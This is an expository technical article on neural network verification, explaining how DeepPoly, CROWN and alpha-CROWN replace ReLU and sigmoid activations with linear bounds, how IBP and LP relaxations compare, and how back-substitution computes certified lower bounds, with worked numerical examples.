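# DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN: linear bounds for neural network verification

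## What neural network verification asks and why it is hard

DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN are algorithms for neural network verification, the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Each algorithm computes a lower bound on the network's output over that set. Both do this by replacing the nonlinear parts of the network with straight lines, which makes the calculation fast but the bound somewhat lower than the true minimum.

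Much of the demand for verification comes from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, often invisible to a person, that change a classifier's output. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small digit classifier and an image of an eight. A standard gradient-based attack, run for 200 steps from 10 random starting points, found no change that fooled the network, but an exhaustive search found one that made it classify the eight as a two. Trying every image one by one is also impractical. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) notes that for the 784-pixel images of the MNIST digit dataset, allowing only two values per pixel gives 2^784 images.

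### The network, the input set and the specification

A ReLU network alternates two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The second is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces each number z by max(0, z). For layer k,

z_k = W_k h_(k−1) + b_k, h_k = max(0, z_k),

where h_0 is the input x. The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its values are the outputs. The number z entering a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation.

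Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output y:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. The range of max(x₁, x₂) is easy to find by hand, so this network is a good test of how much precision a bounding method loses.

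The input set is usually an l-infinity ball of radius ε around a given point x₀. This ball is a box, because each coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. For an image, every pixel may get slightly lighter or darker.

What remains is the specification, the property to prove for every input in the set. Nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog, but "small changes to this picture do not change its label" is easy to formalise. It says that the output for the correct class A stays above the output for every other class B. Since the outputs are affine functions of the last hidden layer h, so is their difference:

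F(x) = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B),

where w_A and w_B are the rows of the last weight matrix that belong to the two classes. The verifier replaces the output layer by this one row, and the specification becomes F(x) > 0 for all x in the set. A ten-class problem gives nine such rows.

Subtracting the outputs before bounding them also gives tighter bounds. Suppose output A is h + 1 and output B is h, with h anywhere between 0 and 2. Bounded separately, A is at least 1 and B is at most 2, so the guaranteed margin is −1 and the proof fails. But A reaches 1 at h = 0 and B reaches 2 at h = 2, so both can't happen at once. Subtracting first cancels h and gives the exact margin, 1.

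Other properties have the same form. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved, for example, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) handles Boolean combinations of linear conditions by building them into the network, with an extra output neuron whose sign indicates whether the property holds.

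Everything now turns on one number, the minimum of F over the input set. The specification holds exactly when that minimum is positive.

### What a verifier may conclude

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a yes or a no. A complete verifier has to determine the sign of the true minimum. A sound but incomplete one can instead compute a lower bound on that minimum. If the bound is positive, so is the minimum, and the property is proved. If the bound is negative, the property may be false, or the bound may just be loose.

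On their own, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers use them inside branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. In practice, the quality of an incomplete method depends on how far its lower bound is below the true minimum and how long the bound takes to compute.

Nearly every method starts from pre-activation bounds, numbers l and u that enclose a neuron's pre-activation for every allowed input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and passes its value through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning it is a linear function over this input set. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and only unstable neurons make the problem nonlinear.

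The number of unstable neurons in a network can vary greatly with the input set. In the max network, if both inputs range from −1 to 1, the three pre-activations range from −2 to 2, −1 to 1 and −1 to 1, so all three neurons are unstable. If x₁ instead lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, all three are stable. The first two are always on and the third is always off, so the network reduces to y = x₁.

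### Why the exact answer is expensive

Once we fix whether each unstable neuron is on or off, the network is a single affine map on the inputs that produce this pattern. Minimising F over those inputs is a linear program (LP), the minimisation of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and can be done in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of patterns, since a naive solver may have to go through 2^n of them for a network with n ReLUs, as Katz and colleagues note. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of this case splitting, and in 2017 it handled networks with 300 ReLUs, though a single query could take hours.

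Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid this blow-up in general, because the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

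One half of the NP-completeness proof shows that a proposed solution is easy to check. The original argument was to guess a violating input and run the network on it, but it did not show that if any violating input exists, one of manageable length does too. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, then solve the resulting linear program.

The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. One version of their construction needs only a single hidden layer, and it works like this:

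- Each of the n Boolean variables becomes an input x_i between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute max(0, ½ − x_i) + max(0, x_i − ½), the distance of x_i from ½. That distance reaches its maximum of ½ only when x_i is exactly 0 or 1.
- Each clause becomes one ReLU, max(0, 1 − the sum of its literals), where a negated variable counts as 1 − x_i. For inputs of 0 and 1, this penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
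- The output y is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties.

So y never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at an input that encodes a satisfying assignment. Proving n/2 − y > 0 on the whole box is therefore equivalent to proving that the formula has no solution. The box is an l-infinity ball of radius ½ and the property is a single linear inequality on the output, so the standard verification problem is already hard.

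The NP-complete problem is finding a violating input. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows to be coNP-hard even for two-layer networks. Restricting the architecture further does not seem to help much. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that limiting width alone cannot make verification tractable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple enumeration methods are essentially optimal, assuming that 3SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm. The running time of these methods has an exponent that grows with depth times input dimension.

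Even approximating a network's robustness is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest change to an input that alters its classification, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the size of this change to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. A fast bounding method therefore cannot be guaranteed to be tight on every network. These are worst-case results, and trained networks are often easier to verify than networks built to encode 3SAT formulas, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

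### The cheap reference point: intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the simplest sound method there is. It keeps one interval per neuron and pushes the intervals forward through the network. If the inputs to an affine layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The pre-activation bounds are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′, and the ReLU turns them into max(0, l) and max(0, u). Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary forward passes through the network. They also concede that the bounds can be quite weak on networks not trained with IBP in mind.

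In the max network, for example, when both inputs are between −1 and 1, the first hidden output lies between 0 and 2, and the other two lie between 0 and 1. IBP therefore bounds y between −1 and 3, although its true range is −1 to 1. For y to reach 3, x₂ would have to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. IBP doesn't rule out this impossible case because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

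The ReLUs do not cause this loss. On the second box, where every neuron is stable and y equals x₁, the true range is 2.5 to 3.5, but IBP returns 1.5 to 4.5. Such errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

### The tight reference point: triangles and a linear program

The alternative is to keep the affine maps exactly as they are and to loosen only the unstable ReLUs. Ehlers introduced the standard way to do it. For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z, bounds l and u, and output h, he replaced the equation h = max(0, z) by three inequalities:

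- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two follow the ReLU's graph from below. The third is the line joining its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u. The relaxation is sound because every true pair (z, h) lies inside the triangle, but the triangle also contains pairs that the neuron cannot produce. The overestimate is largest at z = 0, where h may be as large as −ul/(u − l) although the true output is 0. Tighter pre-activation bounds shrink the triangle, which is why so much of the later work goes into tightening l and u.

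Minimising F subject to the triangles, the affine equations and the input box is a single linear program, with no on/off patterns to enumerate. This method is the LP verifier. On the max network with both inputs between −1 and 1, it bounds y between −1 and 2. The upper bound is too high because, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the triangles allow the first neuron to output 1.5 instead of 1, and the second 0.5 instead of 0. On the second box no neuron needs relaxing, so the LP is exact.

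On the first box, the specifications "y stays below 2.5" and "y stays below 1.5" are both true. The LP can prove only the first, and IBP can prove neither. Even the best relaxation that treats each neuron separately leaves some true specifications unproved.

The LP approach is slow because it needs l and u for every hidden neuron, and making those bounds as tight as the LP allows means solving further linear programs for each neuron in turn. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that practical networks could require millions of these sub-problems, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. Linear programming solvers are also hard to parallelise on graphics processors (GPUs), where neural networks normally run.

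### From Fast-Lin to alpha-CROWN

Later methods were designed to give bounds close to the LP's with computation closer to IBP's. They all keep one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron, so a chain of matrix multiplications can replace the LP solver.

Fast-Lin, from Weng and colleagues in April 2018, bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, it certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.0308 in 156 milliseconds per image. An LP-based method certified 0.0339 but took 20.8 seconds per image. Fast-Lin's radius was 9% smaller, but it ran 133 times faster, which is a good trade-off for most purposes.

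In November 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes and chooses the lower line separately for each neuron. This improved the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. The paper also extended the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh.

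DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, computes essentially the same bounds for ReLU networks as CROWN. It grew out of abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that proves facts about software by running it on whole sets of values at once. The CROWN line of methods came from machine learning research on certifying classifiers against adversarial examples. The two literatures still use different words for the same operations, though Salman and colleagues described both approaches in one framework later in 2019.

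*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented auto_LiRPA, a software library that extends the CROWN calculation from plain layered networks to general computational graphs, including Transformers. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) then introduced alpha-CROWN, which optimises the slope of the lower line for the property being verified instead of setting it by a fixed rule. The paper first appeared in November 2020, but the method is usually dated to 2021, when the paper was presented at ICLR. Alpha-CROWN's descendant, alpha-beta-CROWN, adds branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the stability and safety of learned controllers, with the problem still in the form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box.

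## How DeepPoly replaces a neuron with two lines

DeepPoly splits each hidden neuron into two variables, the pre-activation z and the output h, so that every step of the network is either an affine map or a single activation function. For each variable v it stores two linear expressions and two numbers, which Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, write as (l, u, L, U):

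- L and U are linear expressions in earlier variables (those nearer the input), with L ≤ v ≤ U.
- l and u are numbers, with l ≤ v ≤ u.

In abstract interpretation, the whole collection is called an abstract element, and the rule that fills in the entry for a new variable is called an abstract transformer.

Affine steps add no approximation error, because L and U both equal the affine map. In the max network, the first pre-activation is z₁ = x₁ − x₂, so L = U = x₁ − x₂. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so l = −2 and u = 2. In deeper layers, DeepPoly finds l and u by back-substitution, which rewrites the linear expressions in terms of the inputs.

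The numbers l and u follow from the linear constraints, but storing them makes the activation rules quick to compute, since those rules need little else. DeepPoly must then maintain the invariant that any values satisfying all the linear constraints also lie inside the stored intervals. The intervals must therefore include even values that the constraints allow but the network can never produce, so DeepPoly sometimes stores a negative lower bound for the output of a ReLU.

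A network with n variables therefore needs 2n linear constraints. General convex polyhedra, an older tool from program analysis, would be more precise, but they can need exponentially many constraints, as Singh and colleagues point out in the DeepPoly paper.

### The ReLU rule

DeepPoly represents a stable neuron exactly with a single line. It sets L = U = 0 if u ≤ 0, and L = U = z if l ≥ 0. Only an unstable neuron, where l < 0 < u, needs two different lines.

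There is no real choice about the upper one. The lowest line that stays above the ReLU's graph is the upper side of the triangle relaxation,

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

so DeepPoly and the LP verifier treat the neuron identically from above.

From below, the triangle has two sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. DeepPoly wants a single line. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is again a valid lower bound, so giving weight α to the second and 1 − α to the first yields

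h ≥ αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

Alpha-CROWN later optimises this slope α. Lines outside this family cannot give a tighter lower bound, because any such line below the graph lies on or below a line in the family over the whole interval.

The soundness proof takes a few lines. Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u.

- If z < 0, the true output is 0. The lower line gives αz ≤ 0, and the upper line gives a value of at least 0 because z ≥ l.
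- If z ≥ 0, the true output is z. The lower line gives αz ≤ z. The upper line is at least z exactly when z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), which simplifies to z ≤ u.

So every α between 0 and 1 is safe, provided that l and u are correct.

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is h ≤ 0.75z + 0.75. If α = 1, the lower line is h ≥ z, which allows h = −1 at z = −1. DeepPoly must therefore store the interval [−1, 3] for h. The interval [0, 3] would contain every output of the neuron, but storing it would break the invariant. In general, the stored interval is [αl, u].

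### Choosing the slope by area

DeepPoly chooses α to minimise the area between the two lines, plotted with z on one axis and h on the other. That area is

½(u − l)(u − α(u + l)).

For fixed l and u this is a linear function of α, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The two candidates are:

- α = 0, with area ½u(u − l)
- α = 1, with area ½(−l)(u − l)

DeepPoly picks α = 0 when u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise. For l = −1 and u = 3, the area is 6 with α = 0 and 2 with α = 1, so it picks α = 1. The triangle's area is 1.5. In general, DeepPoly's region is at most twice as large as the triangle.

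α switches from 0 to 1 as u rises past −l. With l = −1, for example, u = 0.99 gives α = 0 and an area of about 0.99, while u = 1.01 gives α = 1 and an area of about 1.01. The area hardly changes, but the lower line's value at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1.

The choice of α affects the final bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one neuron, y = max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a parameter of the network. The pre-activation ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. For w between −1 and 0, DeepPoly uses α = 0 and returns the lower bound 1, which is exact. Just above w = 0, it switches to α = 1 and the bound falls to w, close to 0, even though the true minimum is still 1. This jump is a serious problem for methods that train a network by following the gradient of such bounds.

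*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) measured how often discontinuities occur with several relaxations on a normally trained MNIST network. CROWN had the most because of its adaptive lower line, while IBP had none.

The example also shows a weakness of the area rule. Just above w = 0, DeepPoly picks α = 1 because it gives the smaller area, but α = 0 gives the exact bound, and even plain intervals give a tighter bound than DeepPoly. Area measures how loose a neuron's relaxation is on average over its inputs, but a verifier has to bound the worst case of one particular output. The rule sets α for each neuron separately, without accounting for how later layers use that neuron.

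Every α is sound, so an implementation need not follow the rule. ERAN, the ETH Zurich analyser that includes DeepPoly, offers the area heuristic as an option that is on by default. Singh, Sarita and colleagues use α = 0 for every unstable neuron in their sample specification of DeepPoly. Alpha-CROWN instead searches for good slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case of alpha-CROWN with no optimisation steps and a heuristic slope of 0 or 1.

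### Why not keep both lower lines?

DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides. Together the two sides give a tighter bound than any single line, but keeping both causes problems when a later neuron combines several outputs.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that adds two ReLU outputs, h₁ + h₂. If each output keeps both of its lower constraints, the sum has four: 0, z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂. None is redundant in general, because the signs of z₁ and z₂ determine which is largest. A neuron with p positive weights on unstable ReLUs would have 2^p lower constraints, so thirty such weights would give more than a billion after just one layer. Negative weights multiply the upper constraints in the same way, because the upper bound of −h comes from the lower bound of h.

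The LP verifier avoids listing the combinations by passing all the inequalities to a solver, which is much slower. DeepPoly instead fixes one lower line per neuron before substituting. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for specifying such analyses, in which a user can define a compromise between the two that stores two lower and two upper expressions per neuron. The user must still choose which of them to substitute, or the number of combinations will grow again.

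The bounds on an activation function can also be curved. Zhang and colleagues extended CROWN to quadratic bounds, but minimising the result over the input set is generally a non-convex problem. They keep it convex by restricting which neurons get a quadratic term and whether that term appears in the upper or lower bound.

### Fast-Lin, DeepZ and CROWN

All four of the fast methods use the same upper line for an unstable ReLU. They differ in the lower one.

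Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper line, with slope u/(u − l). DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, does the same for a different reason. It represents the network's possible values as a zonotope, in which every variable is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Its ReLU rule multiplies z by a slope, shifts the result and adds one new noise term. This term moves the line up or down by at most a fixed amount, so the two boundaries must be parallel. The slope u/(u − l) gives the smallest area of any parallel pair.

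CROWN and DeepPoly drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. The table compares the methods on the neuron above and on one with a symmetric range.

| Method | Lower slope α | l = −1, u = 3 | l = −2, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | u/(u − l) | α = 0.75, area 3 | α = 0.5, area 4 |
| CROWN | 1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0 | α = 1, area 2 | α = 1, area 4 |
| DeepPoly | 1 if u > −l, otherwise 0 | α = 1, area 2 | α = 0, area 4 |

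Allowing the two lines to have different slopes improves the results in most experiments. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.00997 with CROWN and 0.00823 with Fast-Lin, but CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.5 for Fast-Lin. Part of the extra time is probably spent computing separate input coefficients for the final upper and lower bounds, which have the same coefficients when the lines are parallel.

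A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound, though. For l = −1 and u = 3, DeepPoly's lower line is above DeepZ's when z is positive but below it when z is negative, so neither region contains the other. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors on their benchmarks. But in the results that ETH Zurich publishes with ERAN, DeepZ verified 79% of the images and DeepPoly 78% on a large convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.2. DeepZ was also faster, taking 7 seconds per image compared with 61 for DeepPoly. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly verified 43% and DeepZ 37%.

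CROWN and DeepPoly themselves differ on ReLUs only when u is exactly −l. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) still gives CROWN's version of the rule, with the tie going to α = 1. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, but they are common in textbook examples, where they can change the answer a lot. All three neurons of the max network tie when both inputs range from −1 to 1. Replacing each hidden output by its upper or lower line, whichever the sign of its weight calls for, gives

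- with DeepPoly's α = 0: ½x₂ − ½ ≤ y ≤ ½x₁ + 3/2, so y is between −1 and 2
- with CROWN's α = 1: x₁ + ½x₂ − ½ ≤ y ≤ ½x₁ + x₂ + 3/2, so y is between −2 and 3

The first result matches the LP verifier. The second is worse than IBP, which gave −1 to 3. CROWN's tie-break could be better than DeepPoly's on another network, but this example shows how much the bounds can depend on α.

### Sigmoid and tanh

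The sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped curves, convex for negative z and concave for positive z. Let g be either of them, with slope g′. DeepPoly draws the lower line through the left endpoint, (l, g(l)), and the upper line through the right endpoint, (u, g(u)). It has two slopes to choose from:

- s = (g(u) − g(l))/(u − l), the slope of the secant, which joins the endpoints
- t = min(g′(l), g′(u)), the smaller of the curve's slopes at the endpoints

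The lower line has slope s if l > 0 and slope t otherwise. The upper line has slope s if u ≤ 0 and slope t otherwise. The stored interval runs from g(l) to g(u).

Both slopes give valid bounds where DeepPoly uses them. The line with slope s is the secant, which lies below a concave curve and above a convex one. The curve is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so t, the smaller of the two endpoint slopes, is its smallest slope between l and u. A line through the left endpoint with slope t therefore never rises above the curve, and by the same argument, a line through the right endpoint with slope t never falls below it.

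When the whole range is on one side of zero, CROWN also uses the secant for one line. For the other line, it allows the tangent at any point in the range. DeepPoly uses the tangent at the endpoint farther from zero, so its rule here is a special case of CROWN's.

The two methods differ most when the range includes zero. DeepPoly then uses slope t for both lines, as DeepZ does. CROWN draws its upper line from the left endpoint so that it is tangent to the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which it finds by binary search. If d would fall beyond u, CROWN uses the secant as the upper line. The lower line is the mirror image, starting from the right endpoint.

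For tanh between −1 and 1, DeepPoly's lines have slope 0.42 and are 0.68 apart. CROWN's have slope 0.82 and are 0.11 apart, so the region between them has about a sixth of the area. But CROWN's upper line reaches 0.87 at z = 1, where tanh is 0.76, while DeepPoly's lines stay between g(l) and g(u). DeepPoly's bound is therefore tighter if the specification depends on this neuron alone, but CROWN's lines will often do better when later layers combine the neuron with others that depend on the same inputs, because they follow the curve more closely.

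DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN for ReLU networks, apart from ties, but their published sigmoid and tanh rules differ. Balauca and colleagues call the two methods mathematically identical, which is not true of those rules.

Secants and tangents can also bound other smooth functions. Li and colleagues use them for the sine function, which appears in models of physical systems. They swap which line is the upper bound and which is the lower between convex and concave regions. Both lines can usually be adjusted for a smooth function, but only the lower one can be adjusted for a ReLU.

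### Max-pooling and new activation functions

Max-pooling layers, common in image networks, output the largest value in each small group of inputs. If one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, that input always wins and DeepPoly copies it exactly. Otherwise DeepPoly picks the input v_k with the largest lower bound and sets

v_k ≤ y ≤ the largest of the upper bounds.

The lower bound is sound because the maximum is at least as large as any single input. The upper bound is a constant, so it doesn't capture how y depends on the inputs. For example, if v₁ lies between 0 and 2 and v₂ between 1 and 4, the rule gives v₂ ≤ y ≤ 4.

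This crude rule can still give tighter bounds than the ReLU rule. Suppose the max network computed max(x₁, x₂) with a max-pooling step instead of three ReLUs. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the rule would give x₁ ≤ y ≤ 1, which yields the exact output range, −1 to 1. So DeepPoly's bounds depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

Each additional activation function needs its own rule and a proof that the rule is sound. Experts have usually derived these rules by hand, but *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) generates them with a language model. The model receives a description of the operation, the meaning of DeepPoly's constraints, two verified rules as examples, and feedback on its earlier attempts. In the paper's main example, it constructs a sound DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a version of the sigmoid made of straight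 segments.

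## How linear bounds are carried backward to the input

The two lines that replace a neuron give bounds on its output in terms of its own pre-activation, but a specification concerns the whole network over a set of inputs. The backward bound pass therefore starts from a linear expression near the output and rewrites it one layer at a time until only the input variables remain. This procedure is called back-substitution in DeepPoly, and CROWN and alpha-CROWN also use it.

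### The backward bound pass

Suppose we want a lower bound on F(x) = a · h + c, where h holds the outputs of the last hidden layer. For a classifier's specification, a is w_A − w_B and c is b_A − b_B. The pass repeatedly updates the coefficients a and the constant c:

1. Go from the outputs h to the pre-activations z. If a neuron's coefficient a_j is positive, replace h_j by its lower line, which multiplies a_j by the slope α_j. If a_j is negative, replace h_j by its upper line, which multiplies a_j by u_j/(u_j − l_j) and adds −a_j u_j l_j/(u_j − l_j) to c, where a_j is the old coefficient.
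2. Go from z to the outputs of the layer before. Since z = Wh + b, add a · b to c and then replace a by aW.
3. Repeat both steps until the only variables left are the inputs x.
4. Concretise the result, a · x + c, by taking its minimum over the input set.

The sign of a neuron's coefficient matters because a lower bound on 2h needs a lower bound on h, while a lower bound on −2h needs an upper bound on h. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, so the term −2h becomes −1.5z − 1.5. Stable neurons add no constant, and their coefficients stay the same if they are on and become 0 if they are off.

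The ReLU steps can only lower the expression, and the affine steps leave its value unchanged. The final a · x + c therefore never exceeds F(x) on the input set, provided that l and u are valid bounds for every hidden neuron. Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound instead.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes the backward pass as a greedy way to approximately solve a linear program. For each neuron, the pass picks one bounding line based on the current sign of that neuron's coefficient and never revisits that choice.

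The bound pass resembles back-propagation, which computes gradients for training. Li and colleagues note that the two take about the same time for a single output. If every neuron is stable, the network is affine and both calculations give its gradient, a. At an unstable neuron, back-propagation multiplies by 0 or 1, depending on whether the neuron is on at one particular input, while the bound pass multiplies by α or u/(u − l) to cover the whole input set.

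### Concretising the result

Minimising a linear function over a box is easy because each coordinate can be set separately. In an l-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀, the worst input moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. The lower bound is

a · x₀ − ε‖a‖₁ + c,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the box has a different width in each direction, for example because pixels must stay within their valid range, the minimum uses the lower end of the range where a coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative.

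For a ball in another norm, l_p, the formula becomes

a · x₀ − ε‖a‖_q + c, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. When p = 2, q is also 2. When p = 1, the attacker can change the coordinates by a total of at most ε. The worst choice applies all of ε to the coordinate whose coefficient has the largest absolute value, so that value, ‖a‖_∞, replaces the sum.

In the auto_LiRPA paper, Xu and colleagues concretise over balls and also over the set of sentences an attacker can produce by replacing up to δ words with synonyms. The linear bound is then a sum with one term per word, and a short dynamic program finds the worst combination of replacements.

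In all these cases the minimum is exact. Any looseness in the final bound comes from the lines that replaced the unstable neurons.

### A worked example

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers of two neurons. Giving every pre-activation and every output its own variable makes twelve in all:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
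- x₅ = max(0, x₃) and x₆ = max(0, x₄)
- x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆
- x₉ = max(0, x₇) and x₁₀ = max(0, x₈)
- x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and x₁₂ = x₁₀

The specification is x₁₁ > x₁₂.

Both x₃ and x₄ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. DeepPoly's tie-break gives α = 0, and the lines are

0 ≤ x₅ ≤ ½x₃ + 1 and 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ ½x₄ + 1.

Next come the bounds on x₇. Plain intervals put x₅ and x₆ between 0 and 2 and therefore x₇ between 0 and 4. The backward pass instead substitutes the upper lines and then the definitions of x₃ and x₄:

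x₇ ≤ ½x₃ + ½x₄ + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound is 0, so x₇ lies between 0 and 3. The bounds improve because x₂ cancels. The backward pass doesn't help for x₈, where it returns −2 to 2, the same range as interval arithmetic gives.

Since x₇ is never negative, the neuron that computes x₉ is always on and x₉ = x₇ exactly. The other neuron is unstable, with 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ ½x₈ + 1. Backward passes from the two outputs then give

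1 ≤ x₁₁ ≤ 5.5 and 0 ≤ x₁₂ ≤ 2.

Subtracting these intervals puts x₁₁ − x₁₂ between −1 and 5.5, which does not prove the specification. DeepPoly therefore adds a thirteenth variable for the difference and starts a backward pass there:

x₁₁ − x₁₂ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1 = x₇ + 1.

The unstable x₁₀ cancels out before the pass has to replace it with a line. The computed bounds on the difference are 1 and 4, so the specification holds. The true range is 1 to 3, so the lower bound, the one needed for the proof, is exact.

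### Why the pass runs backward

Linear bounds can also travel forward. In forward mode, each neuron gets a linear lower and upper bound in terms of the input, and the next layer combines them. Xu and colleagues compare the two directions on a small network whose output is

y = −2 max(0, z₃) + max(0, z₄), with z₃ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and z₄ = 2h₁ + h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two unstable neurons. On their input box, IBP puts y between −56 and 32. Forward mode gives −56 to 24.3, and backward mode gives −42 to 24.3.

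The lower bounds differ because of the order of operations. On this box z₄ is never negative, so max(0, z₄) = z₄. The other neuron has a negative coefficient and needs its upper line, 0.4375z₃ + 15.75. The backward pass substitutes both and collects terms:

y ≥ −0.875(4h₁ − 2h₂) + (2h₁ + h₂) − 31.5 = −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5.

Backward mode chooses a line for h₁ only after combining its coefficients from z₃ and z₄. The combined coefficient is negative, so it uses the upper line. Forward mode bounds z₃ and z₄ separately before combining them, replacing h₁ with its upper line in z₃ and its lower line in z₄, so the two contributions can no longer offset each other.

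Forward mode also takes more computation when the input has many coordinates. For every neuron, it keeps one coefficient per input coordinate, while the backward pass keeps one per output being bounded. An image classifier may have thousands of inputs but only nine specification rows. Xu and colleagues suggest that forward mode may suit networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as generative models.

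### What the pass costs

In a network with L layers of N neurons each, one step back through an affine layer multiplies a row of N coefficients by an N × N matrix, which takes N² multiplications. A backward pass crosses at most L layers, so computing one bound on one neuron takes O(N²L) operations.

A program can bound all the neurons in a layer at once by stacking their rows into a matrix. Each step is then a product of two N × N matrices, which takes about N³ multiplications. Layer k needs about k such steps, so the whole network takes about L²N³/2 multiplications, or O(L²N³). An ordinary forward pass takes about LN². Finding a lower bound for every neuron therefore takes as much computation as about LN/2 forward passes, or 1,500 for six layers of 500 neurons. Finding the upper bounds too doubles that.

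Nearly all of this work goes into computing l and u for the hidden neurons, and very little into the specification itself. DeepPoly finds these bounds by running a separate backward pass from each hidden neuron, working from the first layer onward. Xu and colleagues conclude that this full version cannot scale to large graphs. The usual way to reduce the computation is to get the hidden bounds from a faster method, such as IBP, and run the backward pass only from the output.

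Singh and colleagues point out that an implementation can compromise by running the full pass for only some neurons, or by stopping it at an intermediate layer and concretising with the intervals stored there. In the worked example, stopping immediately would give the looser range of 0 to 4 for x₇.

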